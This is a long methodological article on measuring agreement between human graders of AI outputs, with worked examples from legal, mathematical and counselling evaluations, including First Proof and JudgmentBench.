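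Sterna and colleagues used the median of the four grades for each reply, which limits how much one unusual grader can change the result. Using this grader's grades alone would have made the chatbots look quicker to recognise the problem.

When alpha was calculated separately for each model, it was 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose replies moved from the bottom of the scale to the top. The graders agreed most on the four models that stayed at the bottom throughout (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro), yet the lowest alpha among them was slightly below zero.

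Two graders can agree on almost every reply and still have an alpha near zero. Suppose they rate 30 replies and each gives 29 ones and a single two, but they give the two to different replies. They agree on 28 of the 30, or 93%. With so few twos, chance would produce almost the same amount of disagreement, so alpha is −0.02. The graders agree that the model never recognised the problem, which is the finding that matters. The low alpha shows that they can't agree on which replies were slightly better than the rest, probably because none were.

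Alpha and the ICC therefore describe the graders and the outputs together. The same four students would appear highly reliable on a varied set of chatbots and very unreliable on a set containing only the four that never changed. The kappa paradox is an example of this, because *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can also be interpreted as an intraclass correlation. When nearly every output deserves a pass, there is little variation between outputs for the graders to detect. A negative alpha can also reflect real disagreement, as it has among psychiatrists, so evaluators have to look at the grades to tell whether the cause is disagreement or too little variation between outputs.

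In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two graders rated evidence and explanations from three language models. For explanation coherence, alpha was −0.043, even though 92% of the paired scores were within one point of each other. The paper attributes the low alpha to a narrow range of scores, which is plausible. But it calculated agreement after averaging each grader's ratings across the three models. The graders could have disagreed about which model was best and still had almost identical averages, so these figures can't support a comparison between the models.

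A high kappa can also hide a difference that affects the results. The students in Sterna and colleagues' study also flagged replies that told the user to stop the conversation and seek professional help. Alpha for this flag was only 0.17, and individual students flagged between 6% and 38% of replies. The researchers wrote stricter definitions. One person recoded the flagged replies, and a second independently recoded 43 of them.

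The two coders agreed 83.7% of the time on whether a reply recommended professional help, with a kappa of 0.68. In all seven disagreements, the first coder counted a recommendation and the second did not, a pattern that the kappa value does not show. The first coder counted 24 recommendations and the second counted 17. Sterna and colleagues say their totals may be slight overestimates, but the second coder's count was 29% lower. If that held for all the recoded replies, the published total of 118 recommendations would fall to about 84.

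### Where the thresholds come from

Many papers judge a coefficient by comparing it with a standard scale. The best known comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch offered no evidence for these boundaries and called them "clearly arbitrary". They wanted labels for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on the category for 43% of the patients from Winnipeg (kappa 0.21) and 48% of those from New Orleans (kappa 0.30).

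Later authors turned the labels into general advice. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* says that Landis and Koch recommended the scale as a useful guideline for practitioners, but in the original sentence they claim only that the divisions are useful for discussing their example.

Krippendorff's thresholds for alpha are stricter. Researchers commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. These figures began as a working policy in a 1969 study of television violence that Krippendorff worked on. He later suggested them as a guideline for others, but also advised setting the minimum according to how serious a wrong conclusion would be. That is a better justification than Landis and Koch gave, but it supports choosing a threshold for each study more than it supports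 0.80 in particular.

Other authors use other cut-offs. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* describes a kappa of 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement, but adds in a footnote that many texts call for 0.80. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a teaching text, says the kappa you need depends on how you will use the assessment.

Landis and Koch's labels are particularly misleading when authors apply them to a coefficient other than kappa. In the lopsided set, the graders' agreement would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the two coefficients aren't comparable and that the labels are inappropriate for AC1. If an evaluator calculates both and publishes only the one with the better label, that label isn't evidence that the graders agree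 more.

### What to report

Evaluators should publish the full table of paired grades. For pass/fail verdicts, the table has only four numbers, and readers can use them to calculate any agreement coefficient. For a scale with several levels, the table shows how often each pair of grades occurred, so readers can see whether disagreements were small and whether the graders used only part of the scale. If the study compares models, each model needs its own table, since a pooled table can hide a grader who favours one of them.

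Each grader's mean score or pass rate belongs beside the table. Comparing these figures is the quickest way to spot a difference in severity, and would have immediately revealed the unusual student in the chatbot study.

One suitable coefficient is then usually enough. Cohen's kappa or alpha suits pass/fail verdicts, if the table is included to explain a low value. Weighted kappa suits ordered levels, and an ICC suits numerical scores. If one person graded most of the outputs, the ICC should be the single-grader version. Reporting a second coefficient does no harm if it is clear why the two differ. Schmidt and colleagues got a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846 from the same answers, and either figure alone would give a poor idea of the grading.

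The coefficient should describe the grades from before the graders discussed them. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes a project in which two experts checked whether texts were factually consistent. Their kappa rose from 0.486 to 0.851 after they discussed their disagreements. The discussion may well have improved the labels, but the second figure doesn't measure how closely two experts agree when they work independently.

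The coefficient also needs a confidence interval, as James recommends. With 100 outputs, the 95% interval for kappa is roughly 0.56 to 0.84 in the balanced set and 0.06 to 0.58 in the lopsided one. By Landis and Koch's labels, agreement in the lopsided set could be anything from slight to moderate. Grading more outputs twice would narrow the interval, but a lopsided set needs many more outputs than a balanced one because it contains so few failures.

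## The case for grading a sample twice

Evaluators who recommend double grading treat a disagreement between two competent graders as measurement error. The size of the disagreement shows roughly how far to trust either grade, though not which one is right. With only one grader, the same error is present, but evaluators can't tell how large it is.

The case for grading a sample twice is mainly that it adds little time. If one attorney grades 200 answers at twenty minutes each, the work takes about 67 hours. Having a second attorney regrade 40 of them adds about 13 hours, or a fifth more time. The evaluator then learns how often a verdict depends on who gave it and whether one attorney is stricter than the other. Double grading also catches many mistakes that only one attorney makes, though it can't catch those that both make.

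### The procedure, step by step

Suppose five attorneys wrote ten tasks each, and four models attempted all 50, producing the 200 answers. The work starts with a written standard that describes each verdict and gives examples. The most useful examples are close to the boundary, because graders already agree about the obvious cases. If a memo passes when a partner could send it after light editing, the standard should include one memo that barely passed and one that needed slightly too much editing, and explain each verdict.

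Both graders then try the standard on a trial batch, perhaps ten answers from an older model that isn't part of the study. They grade separately, discuss every difference and rewrite whatever was ambiguous in the standard. The reliability figure excludes the trial batch, because the graders marked it with an unfinished standard and then discussed it.

The first grader now grades all 200 answers in random order, and the evaluator draws the sample for the second grader. Five task authors and four models make 20 combinations, so drawing two answers at random from each gives a sample of 40 that covers every author and model equally. The first grader shouldn't know which answers are in the sample, since she might take more care over them.

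An even spread works badly when one verdict is rare. If ten of the 200 answers failed, a sample of 40 would contain about two of them. The evaluator can instead send the second grader all ten fails and 30 random passes, and weight the results. Suppose the second grader agrees with six of the ten fails and 29 of the 30 passes. Raw agreement is 35 out of 40, or 88%. But fails are 5% of the full set, so the estimate for all 200 answers is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 97%, or about 95%. Both that estimate and the 60% agreement on fails belong in the write-up.

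The second grader sees the task, the answer and the standard, but not the first grade or any comments that came with it. Otherwise she may look for reasons to agree, and the agreement figure will be too high.

The evaluator also has to fix the adjudication rule before seeing any grades. Choosing it afterwards can change which model comes out ahead, even if the evaluator doesn't mean to favor one. Suppose both attorneys pass 20 of the 40 answers, both fail 14, and they disagree about six. If an answer needs both votes to pass, the pass rate is 50%. If one vote is enough, it is 65%. With a third attorney to break ties, it falls somewhere in between. Each model has ten answers in the sample, so if four of the six disputed answers came from the same model, switching from the first rule to the second would raise that model's pass rate by 40 percentage points.

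The rule should also cover the 160 answers that only one attorney graded. The simplest policy is to keep the first attorney's grades for all 200 answers as the main result and report the second attorney's grades beside them. Replacing 40 of the first attorney's grades with joint verdicts would hold those 40 answers to a different standard from the other 160.

Finally, each grader regrades a few early answers near the end, mixed in with new ones, to check for drift. Ten repeats will reveal only a large change. If the differences between a grader's early and late scores have a standard deviation of one point, the average change is uncertain by about 0.7 points either way. Grading in random order protects better against drift, because it spreads any drift over all the models.

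### What small samples can say

If the two attorneys agree on 34 of the 40 answers, agreement is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 93%. The table shows how the interval narrows with more outputs. The values in the kappa column apply when about half the outputs pass.

| Outputs graded twice | Same verdict | 95% interval for agreement | 95% interval for a kappa of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
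| 20 | 17 | 64% to 95% | 0.39 to 1.00 |
| 40 | 34 | 71% to 93% | 0.48 to 0.92 |
| 100 | 85 | 77% to 91% | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| 200 | 170 | 79% to 89% | 0.60 to 0.80 |

Grading 40 outputs twice is enough to rule out very poor agreement. If the attorneys really agreed only 60% of the time, they would match on 34 or more of 40 less than once in a thousand samples. But 40 outputs are too few to distinguish 80% agreement from 90%, or to estimate agreement precisely for individual models. With ten answers per model, nine matches would give an interval of 60% to 98%. Even 40 matches out of 40 would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 7%.

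Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many outputs. Forty outputs are enough for an evaluator who only needs to know whether the grading is sound. An evaluator who plans to publish a two-point difference between models would need far more, and would do better to have the same experts grade both models.

### Linking sets and the many-facet Rasch model

Experts who divide the outputs between them can still compare their standards if they all grade a shared sample, called a linking set. Suppose two experts both grade the same 20 outputs. The first averages 6.1 out of ten and the second 7.0, and the differences between their paired scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the average difference is 1.5 ÷ √20, or 0.34. Multiplying by 2.09, the factor for a 95% confidence interval with 20 pairs, gives a margin of 0.7. The first expert is therefore stricter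 by 0.9 points, give or take 0.7.

The evaluator can use this gap to adjust the other grades, but the adjustment is as uncertain as the gap itself. Suppose the stricter expert graded all of model X's remaining answers, averaging 6.4, and the milder expert graded all of model Y's, averaging 7.0. Adding 0.9 to X's score makes it 7.3, which is 0.3 points ahead of Y. Since the adjustment could be wrong by 0.7, the evaluator can't say which model is better. The linking set is still useful, because the raw scores alone would have made Y look clearly better.

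With more than two experts, or tasks of very different difficulty, subtracting averages becomes unwieldy. The many-facet Rasch model estimates everything together:

log(chance of grade k ÷ chance of grade k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold for step k

Software searches for the values of quality, difficulty, severity and the thresholds that best fit all the grades at once. A grader who is one unit stricter on this scale lowers a 50% chance of passing to 27%, and a 90% chance to 77%.

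The model can be used to compare all the graders' standards only if shared outputs connect them, directly or through other graders. It can't be used to compare the standards of the two pairs of judges who rated Betty's and George's groups, because no shared outputs connect one pair to the other.

Graders can be compared through a chain of shared outputs, but each link adds uncertainty. If A shares 20 outputs with B, and B shares a different 20 with C, the estimated gap between A and C includes the uncertainty of both links. If each link has an uncertainty of 0.7 points, the uncertainty between A and C is about 1.0, and between A and a fourth grader at the end of the chain it would be 1.2. Having everyone grade the same set avoids this buildup. The set should include good and bad answers from every model, because two experts may agree about bad answers and disagree about good ones.

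The basic Rasch model also assumes that a grader is equally strict with every output. Dubois and colleagues use a closely related regression model that can drop this assumption by adding a term for each combination of grader and item. The term helps separate a grader's consistent habit of marking certain questions down from random noise. They can then simulate grades from the fitted model and calculate Krippendorff's alpha for each simulation, which gives a range of plausible values instead of a single figure.

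They also suggest deciding beforehand how large a difference in severity would matter. Two graders count as interchangeable only if the whole interval for the gap between them lies within that tolerance. If the tolerance is half a point, the experts in the example fail the test, since their gap could be anything from 0.2 to 1.6. But they haven't been shown to differ by more than that either, so the evaluator needs a larger linking set.

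### When there is only one expert

A lone expert can measure part of her grading error by regrading some outputs after a few weeks, in a new order and without seeing her old grades. Suppose she gives the same grade to 34 of 40 outputs. If every output is equally easy to misjudge, each grade has about an 8% chance of differing from the one she would usually give. The changes will probably cluster on borderline outputs, though. Regrading can't reveal whether she is consistently harsh or lenient, so she is likely to agree with herself more often than with a colleague.

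A colleague can also plant answers of known quality among the real ones, such as a sound memo altered to cite a repealed statute. This partly tests validity, which agreement between two graders doesn't. If the expert catches nine of ten planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between 60% and 98%. The main weakness is that planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own errors.

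If nobody else works in the field, a specialist from a neighbouring one can grade part of the work a second time. A trademark attorney may be unable to judge whether a patent claim is well drafted, but can check whether the cited cases exist and whether the argument follows from them. The resulting agreement figure applies only to the criteria that both experts graded.

### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that people have solved but whose solutions are not yet published. Its first batch, in February 2026, was not formally graded. The organisers posted ten problems, allowed about a week for answers, and left mathematicians to discuss them on a message board. OpenAI's chief scientist said that six of the company's ten solutions had a high chance of being correct. Within hours, mathematicians had pointed to possible holes in at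 least one of the six (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). The organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet (Moskowitz, *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*).

The organisers graded the second batch formally. They ran four AI systems on ten new problems and brought 30 expert referees to Harvard for two days in June (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). The systems produced 39 solutions rather than 40, because an error in OpenAI's API left one system without an answer to problem 6. The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked.

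Referees could choose from four verdicts, modelled on those of mathematics journals: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. A solution passed if it got one of the first two. The line between minor and major revisions therefore decided the score, and some referees asked where it was. The editors told them that revisions were minor if they were so confident a mathematician in the field could fix the error that they wouldn't need to check the correction. The editors also ruled that a comprehensible and correct solution had to pass, however bad its writing or citations.

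Under this test, referees decide what they would do next, which is more concrete than judging how large an error is. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair a solution to problem 10, so it clearly needed major revisions. All three referees of one solution to problem 1 complained of egregious missing citations, but the mathematics was correct, so it needed only minor revisions.

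The editors read the referees' reports and settled on one verdict for each solution:

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The editors' summaries include two notable disagreements between referees. On problem 1, one referee called ProofCouncil's solution essentially flawless, while the other wanted minor revisions because some passages were hard to understand. The editors chose minor revisions. On problem 8, the referees debated whether ProofCouncil's solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection. It relied on a supposedly known fact that wasn't in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove,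 and the editors rejected the solution. On problem 10, one referee placed ChatGPT's solution between major revisions and rejection, but all three referees recommended major revisions, and the editors agreed.

The editors took the lower verdict in both splits. The report gives no formula for combining verdicts, so another board might have chosen differently. Neither choice affected the number of passes, because the two verdicts in each split were either both passes or both fails.

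Unanimous verdicts can also depend on the grading standard. Problem 3 was to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds. ProofCouncil proved it for two families of values and disproved it for most values above one third. The human authors' solution used a different method and proved it only for probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶, so nobody had a complete answer. All three referees recommended minor revisions. A board that required a complete answer would have given ProofCouncil five passes instead of six.

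Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives ProofCouncil's score as six or seven because some answers were close to an unclear threshold. The range may also reflect the missing answer to problem 6. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that ProofCouncil's answer would have been judged flawless, since it had done at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem.

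First Proof's grading is much better evidence than an unrefereed message board, but it doesn't cleanly measure reliability. The referees worked at the same meeting and could ask each other mathematical questions, although the editors told them to make their own judgements. In the problem 8 case, they evidently discussed the verdict itself. That may well have improved the decision, but their recommendations probably agree more than those of referees working alone. The report publishes the individual recommendations, so readers can at least see where the referees disagreed.

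The design also has no links between problems, because each problem had its own three referees, 30 in total, and nobody graded solutions to two different problems. Within a problem, largely the same people judged all four systems, so comparisons between systems are fairly safe. But fitting a Rasch model wouldn't show whether no system solved problem 4 because the problem was hard or because its referees were strict. Difficulty is by far the likelier explanation given the referees' comments, which noted that one solution stated two false inequalities on its first page and another proved a weaker theorem than the one in the question.

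A mathematician from a neighbouring field could have caught some of the errors. ChatGPT's solution to problem 4 attributed the key theorem to a numbered proposition in an earlier paper, which contains no such statement. Anyone able to read the paper could have checked that. Its solution to problem 5 cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it held only almost everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have struggled to isolate that mistake.

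Thirty referees worked for two days, which is 60 days of expert time, or about a day and a half per solution. Even so, only one referee checked each human solution before the test, and at least one referee of the AI solutions had evidently written the problem.

### The third batch

First Proof published its third set of results, *Third Batch* (2026), on 14 October. Thirty reviewers met for two days to grade five systems on ten new problems, scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Separate scores remove an ambiguity in the second batch, where "minor revisions" could mean either a small mathematical gap or a correct proof with missing citations. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, but only seven of its solutions had adequate citations, and a third received negative average scores for exposition.

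*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports correctness scores on a scale from −1 to 1, where a solution counts as correct at 0.5 or above. GPT-6 Astra had seven correct solutions, MerLean four, and Humanize, which uses an open-weight model, none. Anthropic's Siege had three and declined to answer five problems, for which it scored zero. Declining was sensible because wrong answers could now lose points.

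A numerical cut-off is clearer than an editorial discussion, but it can make the result depend on the number of referees. Suppose the score is the average of the referees' grades. A solution that gets 1 from one referee and 0 from another scores 0.5 and counts as correct, but a 0 from a third referee would lower the average to 0.33, and the solution would fail. Each solution had two or three referees, so the organisers' choice of which solutions got a third could matter in close cases.

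First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June. The systems have surely improved, but two problems out of ten is a small difference, and the October batch had new problems and a new scoring system. The organisers could make future batches easier to compare by mixing a few old solutions from each referee's field in with the new ones. That would show whether the referees' standards had changed, though not whether the new problems were easier.

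### Three sets of counselling ratings

Research on counselling training shows what happens when a project can do only a little double grading. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) tested whether language models could help predict experts' ratings of 195 practice conversations. In each one, a student counselled an actor or a fellow student, and an expert rated the student's overall performance, usually from 1 to 5.

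In the first set, medical students talked to a patient worried about a tick bite. One expert rated all 57 sessions, and a second independently rated 15% of them, or about nine. Their intraclass correlation was 0.80, but with nine sessions the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.95, which rules out little more than very poor agreement.

The second set is more puzzling. Four experts divided 53 conversations about vaccinating a baby, each giving the main rating for 13 or 14. On subsets with two ratings, the intraclass correlation was between 0.77 and 0.85. Yet on six sessions that the experts shared for calibration, alpha was only 0.24. All four experts rated five of these sessions and two rated the sixth, which makes 31 pairs of ratings. The two ratings were identical in 42% of the pairs and within one point of each other in 94%.

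Hallmen and André attribute the low alpha to a lack of variation among the six sessions, which is plausible given how low alpha was for the chatbots that never changed. But the 94% is weak evidence that the experts agreed. Most ratings in these collections are 3 or 4, and two people choosing between 3 and 4 at random would always be within one point of each other and would match exactly half the time. Six sessions are too few to tell whether alpha was low because the experts disagreed or because the sessions were too similar. A shared set chosen to include some clearly good and clearly bad conversations would have been far more informative.

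In the third set, trainee teachers practised 85 conversations with parents. Each session received a rating from one of four school counselling experts, and all four rated 24 of the sessions on a similar question about how helpful the conversation was. The intraclass correlation was 0.53 for a single expert and 0.82 for the average of four. The 0.53 applies here because each rating the models had to predict came from one expert.

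This figure helps interpret the study's main result, a correlation of 0.60 between the prediction system's rankings and the experts' ratings of these conversations. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.53, even a perfect measure of the students' true performance would have a correlation of only about √0.53, or 0.73, with it, so 0.73 is a fairer comparison for the system than 1. Hallmen and André treat it as a rough reference and not a strict ceiling. Without the 24 shared sessions, they could not have told how much of the shortfall came from the experts and how much from the system.

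The third set also shows the problem with changing a scale without linking the new ratings to the old ones. After the first 24 sessions, the project replaced its five-point scale with a four-point one, and nobody rated any session on both versions of the question. The researchers then had to decide how to convert a 3 out of 4 to the old scale. The correlation between an earlier version of their system and the experts' ratings ranged from 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the conversion.

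They rejected the conversion that gave 0.58 because the system reached only about 0.51 within each period, where the conversion made no difference. The extra accuracy probably came from an artificial gap between the two periods. They chose evenly spaced values instead, which gave 0.53. The separate helpfulness ratings supported this choice because they were about the same for the early and later sessions. The analysis was careful, but the experts could have answered the question directly by rewatching some of the first 24 recordings and rating them on the new scale.

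## The case for one expert with a better-posed question

Two attorneys can give a memo different overall marks even when they agree on the quality of each part. Suppose both think its legal analysis deserves 9 out of 10 and its writing deserves 4. One attorney counts the analysis for 80% of the overall mark and gives the memo 8. The other counts analysis and writing equally and gives it 6.5. Double grading would reveal the gap but not its cause. If the instructions had specified how much the writing counts, both attorneys would have given the same mark, and one of them would have been enough.

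On this view, many unreliable grades come from questions that leave graders to decide what quality means. The same graders can agree much more on one question than on another. In *MATRI* (2026), an evaluation of a maternal health assistant, three medical professionals had a weighted kappa of 0.45 when they judged whether answers were correct, but only 0.14 when they judged how well the answers communicated. Part of that gap may be because the answers communicated about equally well, since kappa is low when outputs vary little. But how well an answer communicates is also a much vaguer question than whether it is correct.

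Legal exams provide more direct evidence. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58. In a German mock exam, the spread between correctors was 5.25 points without a marking scheme and still 2.94 with one. The comparison involved two different groups, so the scheme may not explain all of the difference.

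Evaluators can also ask experts a question they already answer at work. *Calling for a re‐evaluation of the data required*, a paper on dental training, cites evidence that assessors disagree less when the scale matches their expertise and the trainee's growing independence. The First Proof editors did something similar when they defined a minor revision as one the referee wouldn't need to check.

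### Breaking a task into criteria

A rubric replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. Suppose a model has to advise a client who wants to patent a folding bicycle hinge. Instead of asking whether the memo "analyses earlier patents well", the rubric might contain these criteria:

| Criterion | Points | What the grader still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Names the earlier patent that describes a similar hinge | 2 | Almost nothing |
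| States correctly that it predates the client's application | 2 | Almost nothing |
| Explains whether the client's new locking pin would have been obvious to an engineer | 4 | Whether the explanation is sound |
| Recommends narrowing the claim, or gives a defensible reason not to | 2 | Whether an unexpected reason is defensible |

The points set each part's weight in advance, so graders can't apply their own. The narrow wording also keeps a grader from excusing a missed patent because the prose is elegant. *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert-written rubrics for finance and law, required each criterion to cover exactly one aspect and to be either true or false. Yes/no criteria can also help machine graders. In *RubricsTree* (2026), they raised one such grader's agreement with six experts from 0.29 to 0.88.

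Some judgement always remains. In the example, the obviousness criterion carries the most points because it is the hardest part of the task, and it is also where two attorneys are most likely to differ. Removing it would make the grades more reliable, but the rubric would then measure only whether a model can find patents and read dates.

### How rubrics fail

A double-barrelled criterion covers two or more things at once. AACSB's *Scoring Students’ Critical Thinking at Scale* (2026), a sponsored article by staff of the assessment company Peregrine Global Services, describes one that covered assumptions, biases, other perspectives and ethical considerations. A student who spots the assumptions but ignores the ethics could reasonably get a high or a low mark. Ten or eleven faculty members scored 50 student responses in each of five subjects, and agreement on this criterion was weaker in several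 subjects. Peregrine has since rewritten the criterion, but the article doesn't report whether agreement improved.

Halo effects occur when a grader's overall impression affects the marks on individual criteria. An attorney who admires a memo's reasoning may assume that its citations are accurate and award those points without checking the citations. Even if the task is split into ten criteria, all ten scores then reflect the same opinion. Grading one criterion across all the memos before moving to the next makes halo effects less likely, although the grader has to open each memo several times.

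Rubrics can also omit qualities that their author didn't foresee, which is why the Remote Labor Index abandoned rubrics. Review by a second expert only partly solves this problem. In *PRBench*, an independent expert marked each criterion as agree or disagree, and experts agreed on the validity of 93.9% of them. This supports the criteria that were listed, but a reviewer can approve every one without noticing that another is missing.

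A valid answer that the examiner didn't foresee can also lose points. Nagl gives an example in which question A is worth four points and question B six, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate who makes a defensible case for no has nothing to say about B. If the examiner marks that answer out of ten, it can earn at most four points, but if the examiner marks it out of four, it can earn full marks for much less work. No formula resolves this, so the examiner has to decide in advance how to compare the two routes.

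Finally, the weights can be wrong. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 rubrics written by human experts. Of the 48 they could score for this, 10 tended to give less weight to the more essential criteria. Five expert personas simulated by GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential, so the result shows a disagreement between a model and the human experts, who may sometimes have been right. A stronger result is that an answer that failed the lowest-weighted essential criterion but met all the others would still keep 95% of its score on average. If such a mistake would make a memo unusable, the rubric's author needs to list it as an automatic fail instead of deducting a few points.

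### The choice of scale

Graders usually agree more often on yes/no verdicts than on finer scales, but Nagl warns that coarse scales achieve this partly by discarding information. Suppose one attorney always scores a point lower than another on a ten-point scale, so their scores never match. If the pass mark is 6, they still give the same verdict on every memo except those that one scores 5 and the other 6. Switching to pass/fail raises their agreement from zero to perhaps 85% without changing either attorney's standard, but it also gives a barely adequate memo the same grade as an excellent one.

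*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 by having twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on all three. The students' average agreed best with the models' average on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. Graders could use fractions on every scale, so this doesn't show that six levels are better than eleven. The agreement was also between two panels, both highly reliable on all three scales, so it is weak evidence about which scale suits a single expert.

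The descriptions of the grading levels probably matter more than the number of levels. An attorney can choose between "send after light editing" and "return to the author", while each grader has to invent the difference between a 6 and a 7 if neither is described. Yes or no is enough for a checkable fact, but three or four described levels record more of what the expert noticed about the quality of an argument.

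### Choosing between two outputs

In comparative judgement, the grader picks the better of two outputs instead of assigning each a level. The method goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people distinguish between two things more reliably than they assign a value to a single thing. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, add that people interpret the points on a rating scale differently, a problem that comparative judgement avoids.

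When a grader chooses between two outputs, the grader's severity cancels out, just as it does when one grader scores both. If an attorney would score two memos 70 and 60, and a stricter colleague would score them 50 and 40, both would choose the first memo.

Direct choices also have two advantages over scores. The grader judges both outputs at the same moment, so her standard has little time to drift. And a generous grader who would give two excellent memos the maximum score still has to choose between them.

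To turn choices into scores, researchers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength θ:

chance that A beats B = exp(θA) ÷ (exp(θA) + exp(θB))

Suppose an attorney compares models A and B on 20 tasks and prefers A on 15, odds of three to one. She then compares B and C on 30 other tasks and prefers B on 20, odds of two to one. The statistical model multiplies these odds to estimate that she would prefer A to C by six to one, or 86% of the time, although she never compared them. If C's strength is set at 0, B's is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69, and A's is the natural logarithm of 6, or 1.79. This estimate assumes that one number can describe each model's strength. It would be wrong if C were especially good at the kind of task that A handles badly.

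### JudgmentBench

Yang and colleagues compared the two remedies directly in *JudgmentBench*. They took 30 tasks and their rubrics from a private collection by the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks included revising an indemnification clause and drafting questions for a client interview. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three intended levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). The prompt set the level for six qualities at once, including completeness, precision and nuance. The researchers generated 50 versions of each answer.

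The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, an attorney received one answer at each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. Attorneys alternated between the methods from task to task, and never used both on the same task. Together they produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices. Yang and colleagues then checked how well each method recovered the intended order:

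| | Choosing between two | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling attorneys | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single comparisons that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The advantage looks enormous when measured by rank correlation but modest when measured by the win rate in the second row. One reason is that random judgements give a correlation of 0 but a win rate of 50%. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, the win rates become 0.34 and 0.08.

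Pooling explains most of the remaining difference. Attorneys made between 11 and 23 choices for each pair of levels in each task. If 17 attorneys each have a 66.9% chance of matching the intended order, and their errors are independent, the majority will match it about 93% of the time. If each has a 54.2% chance, the majority will match it only about 64% of the time. After pooling, the actual share of pairs in the intended order was between 83% and 97%, depending on the levels.

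The win rate is therefore the more useful figure for an evaluator with one expert and a single pair of answers. One attorney's choice departed from the intended order a third of the time, but she can pool her choices over many tasks. If she compares two models on 30 tasks and has a 67% chance of favouring the better one on each, that model has about a 96% chance of winning a majority. This works only if her mistakes vary from task to task, because a steady preference for one model's style won't average out.

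The study can't show which method makes attorneys agree more, because they usually saw different versions of the answers and only three identical pairs had more than one grader. When two attorneys chose between the same two levels for the same task, they favoured the same level just 55% of the time.

### Testing the result

Some of the attorneys' "wrong" choices may have been correct, because the answer intended to be excellent may not always have been better than the one intended to be good. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer in only 69 of 100 trials. Yang and colleagues chose this subtle difference to keep the comparisons from being too easy.

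Length is a bigger problem. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones, and a grader who always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. The attorneys clearly didn't do that, but length may still have influenced them. To find out, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent answers and generated new, longer versions of the weaker ones. Twelve of the original attorneys judged 300 of these new pairs. The excellent answer won 43.7% of them, compared with 70.3% of the original pairs.

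If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent answers would win 57.0% of the time against answers of the same length, halfway between those figures. About two thirds of their original advantage over chance would then be associated with length. This isn't necessarily bias, since a longer memo may cover more issues, and the rewritten answers may really have been better. But 57.0% is not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between the methods would remain if the answers were the same length.

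The rubrics may also have been poorly suited to the differences that the researchers created. In about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, both answers earned the same points. Most of the criteria that Yang and colleagues examined in detail concerned completeness, and two answers can mention the same issues while reasoning about them very differently. More graders wouldn't fix this, because their average would converge on whatever the rubric measures. Nagl similarly objects that the prompts raised or lowered every quality together, whereas real answers often differ in which issues they address, which rubrics are good at detecting. *JudgmentBench* is good evidence against relying on these rubrics to detect small differences in overall quality, but it doesn't show that a rubric designed for those differences would do equally badly.

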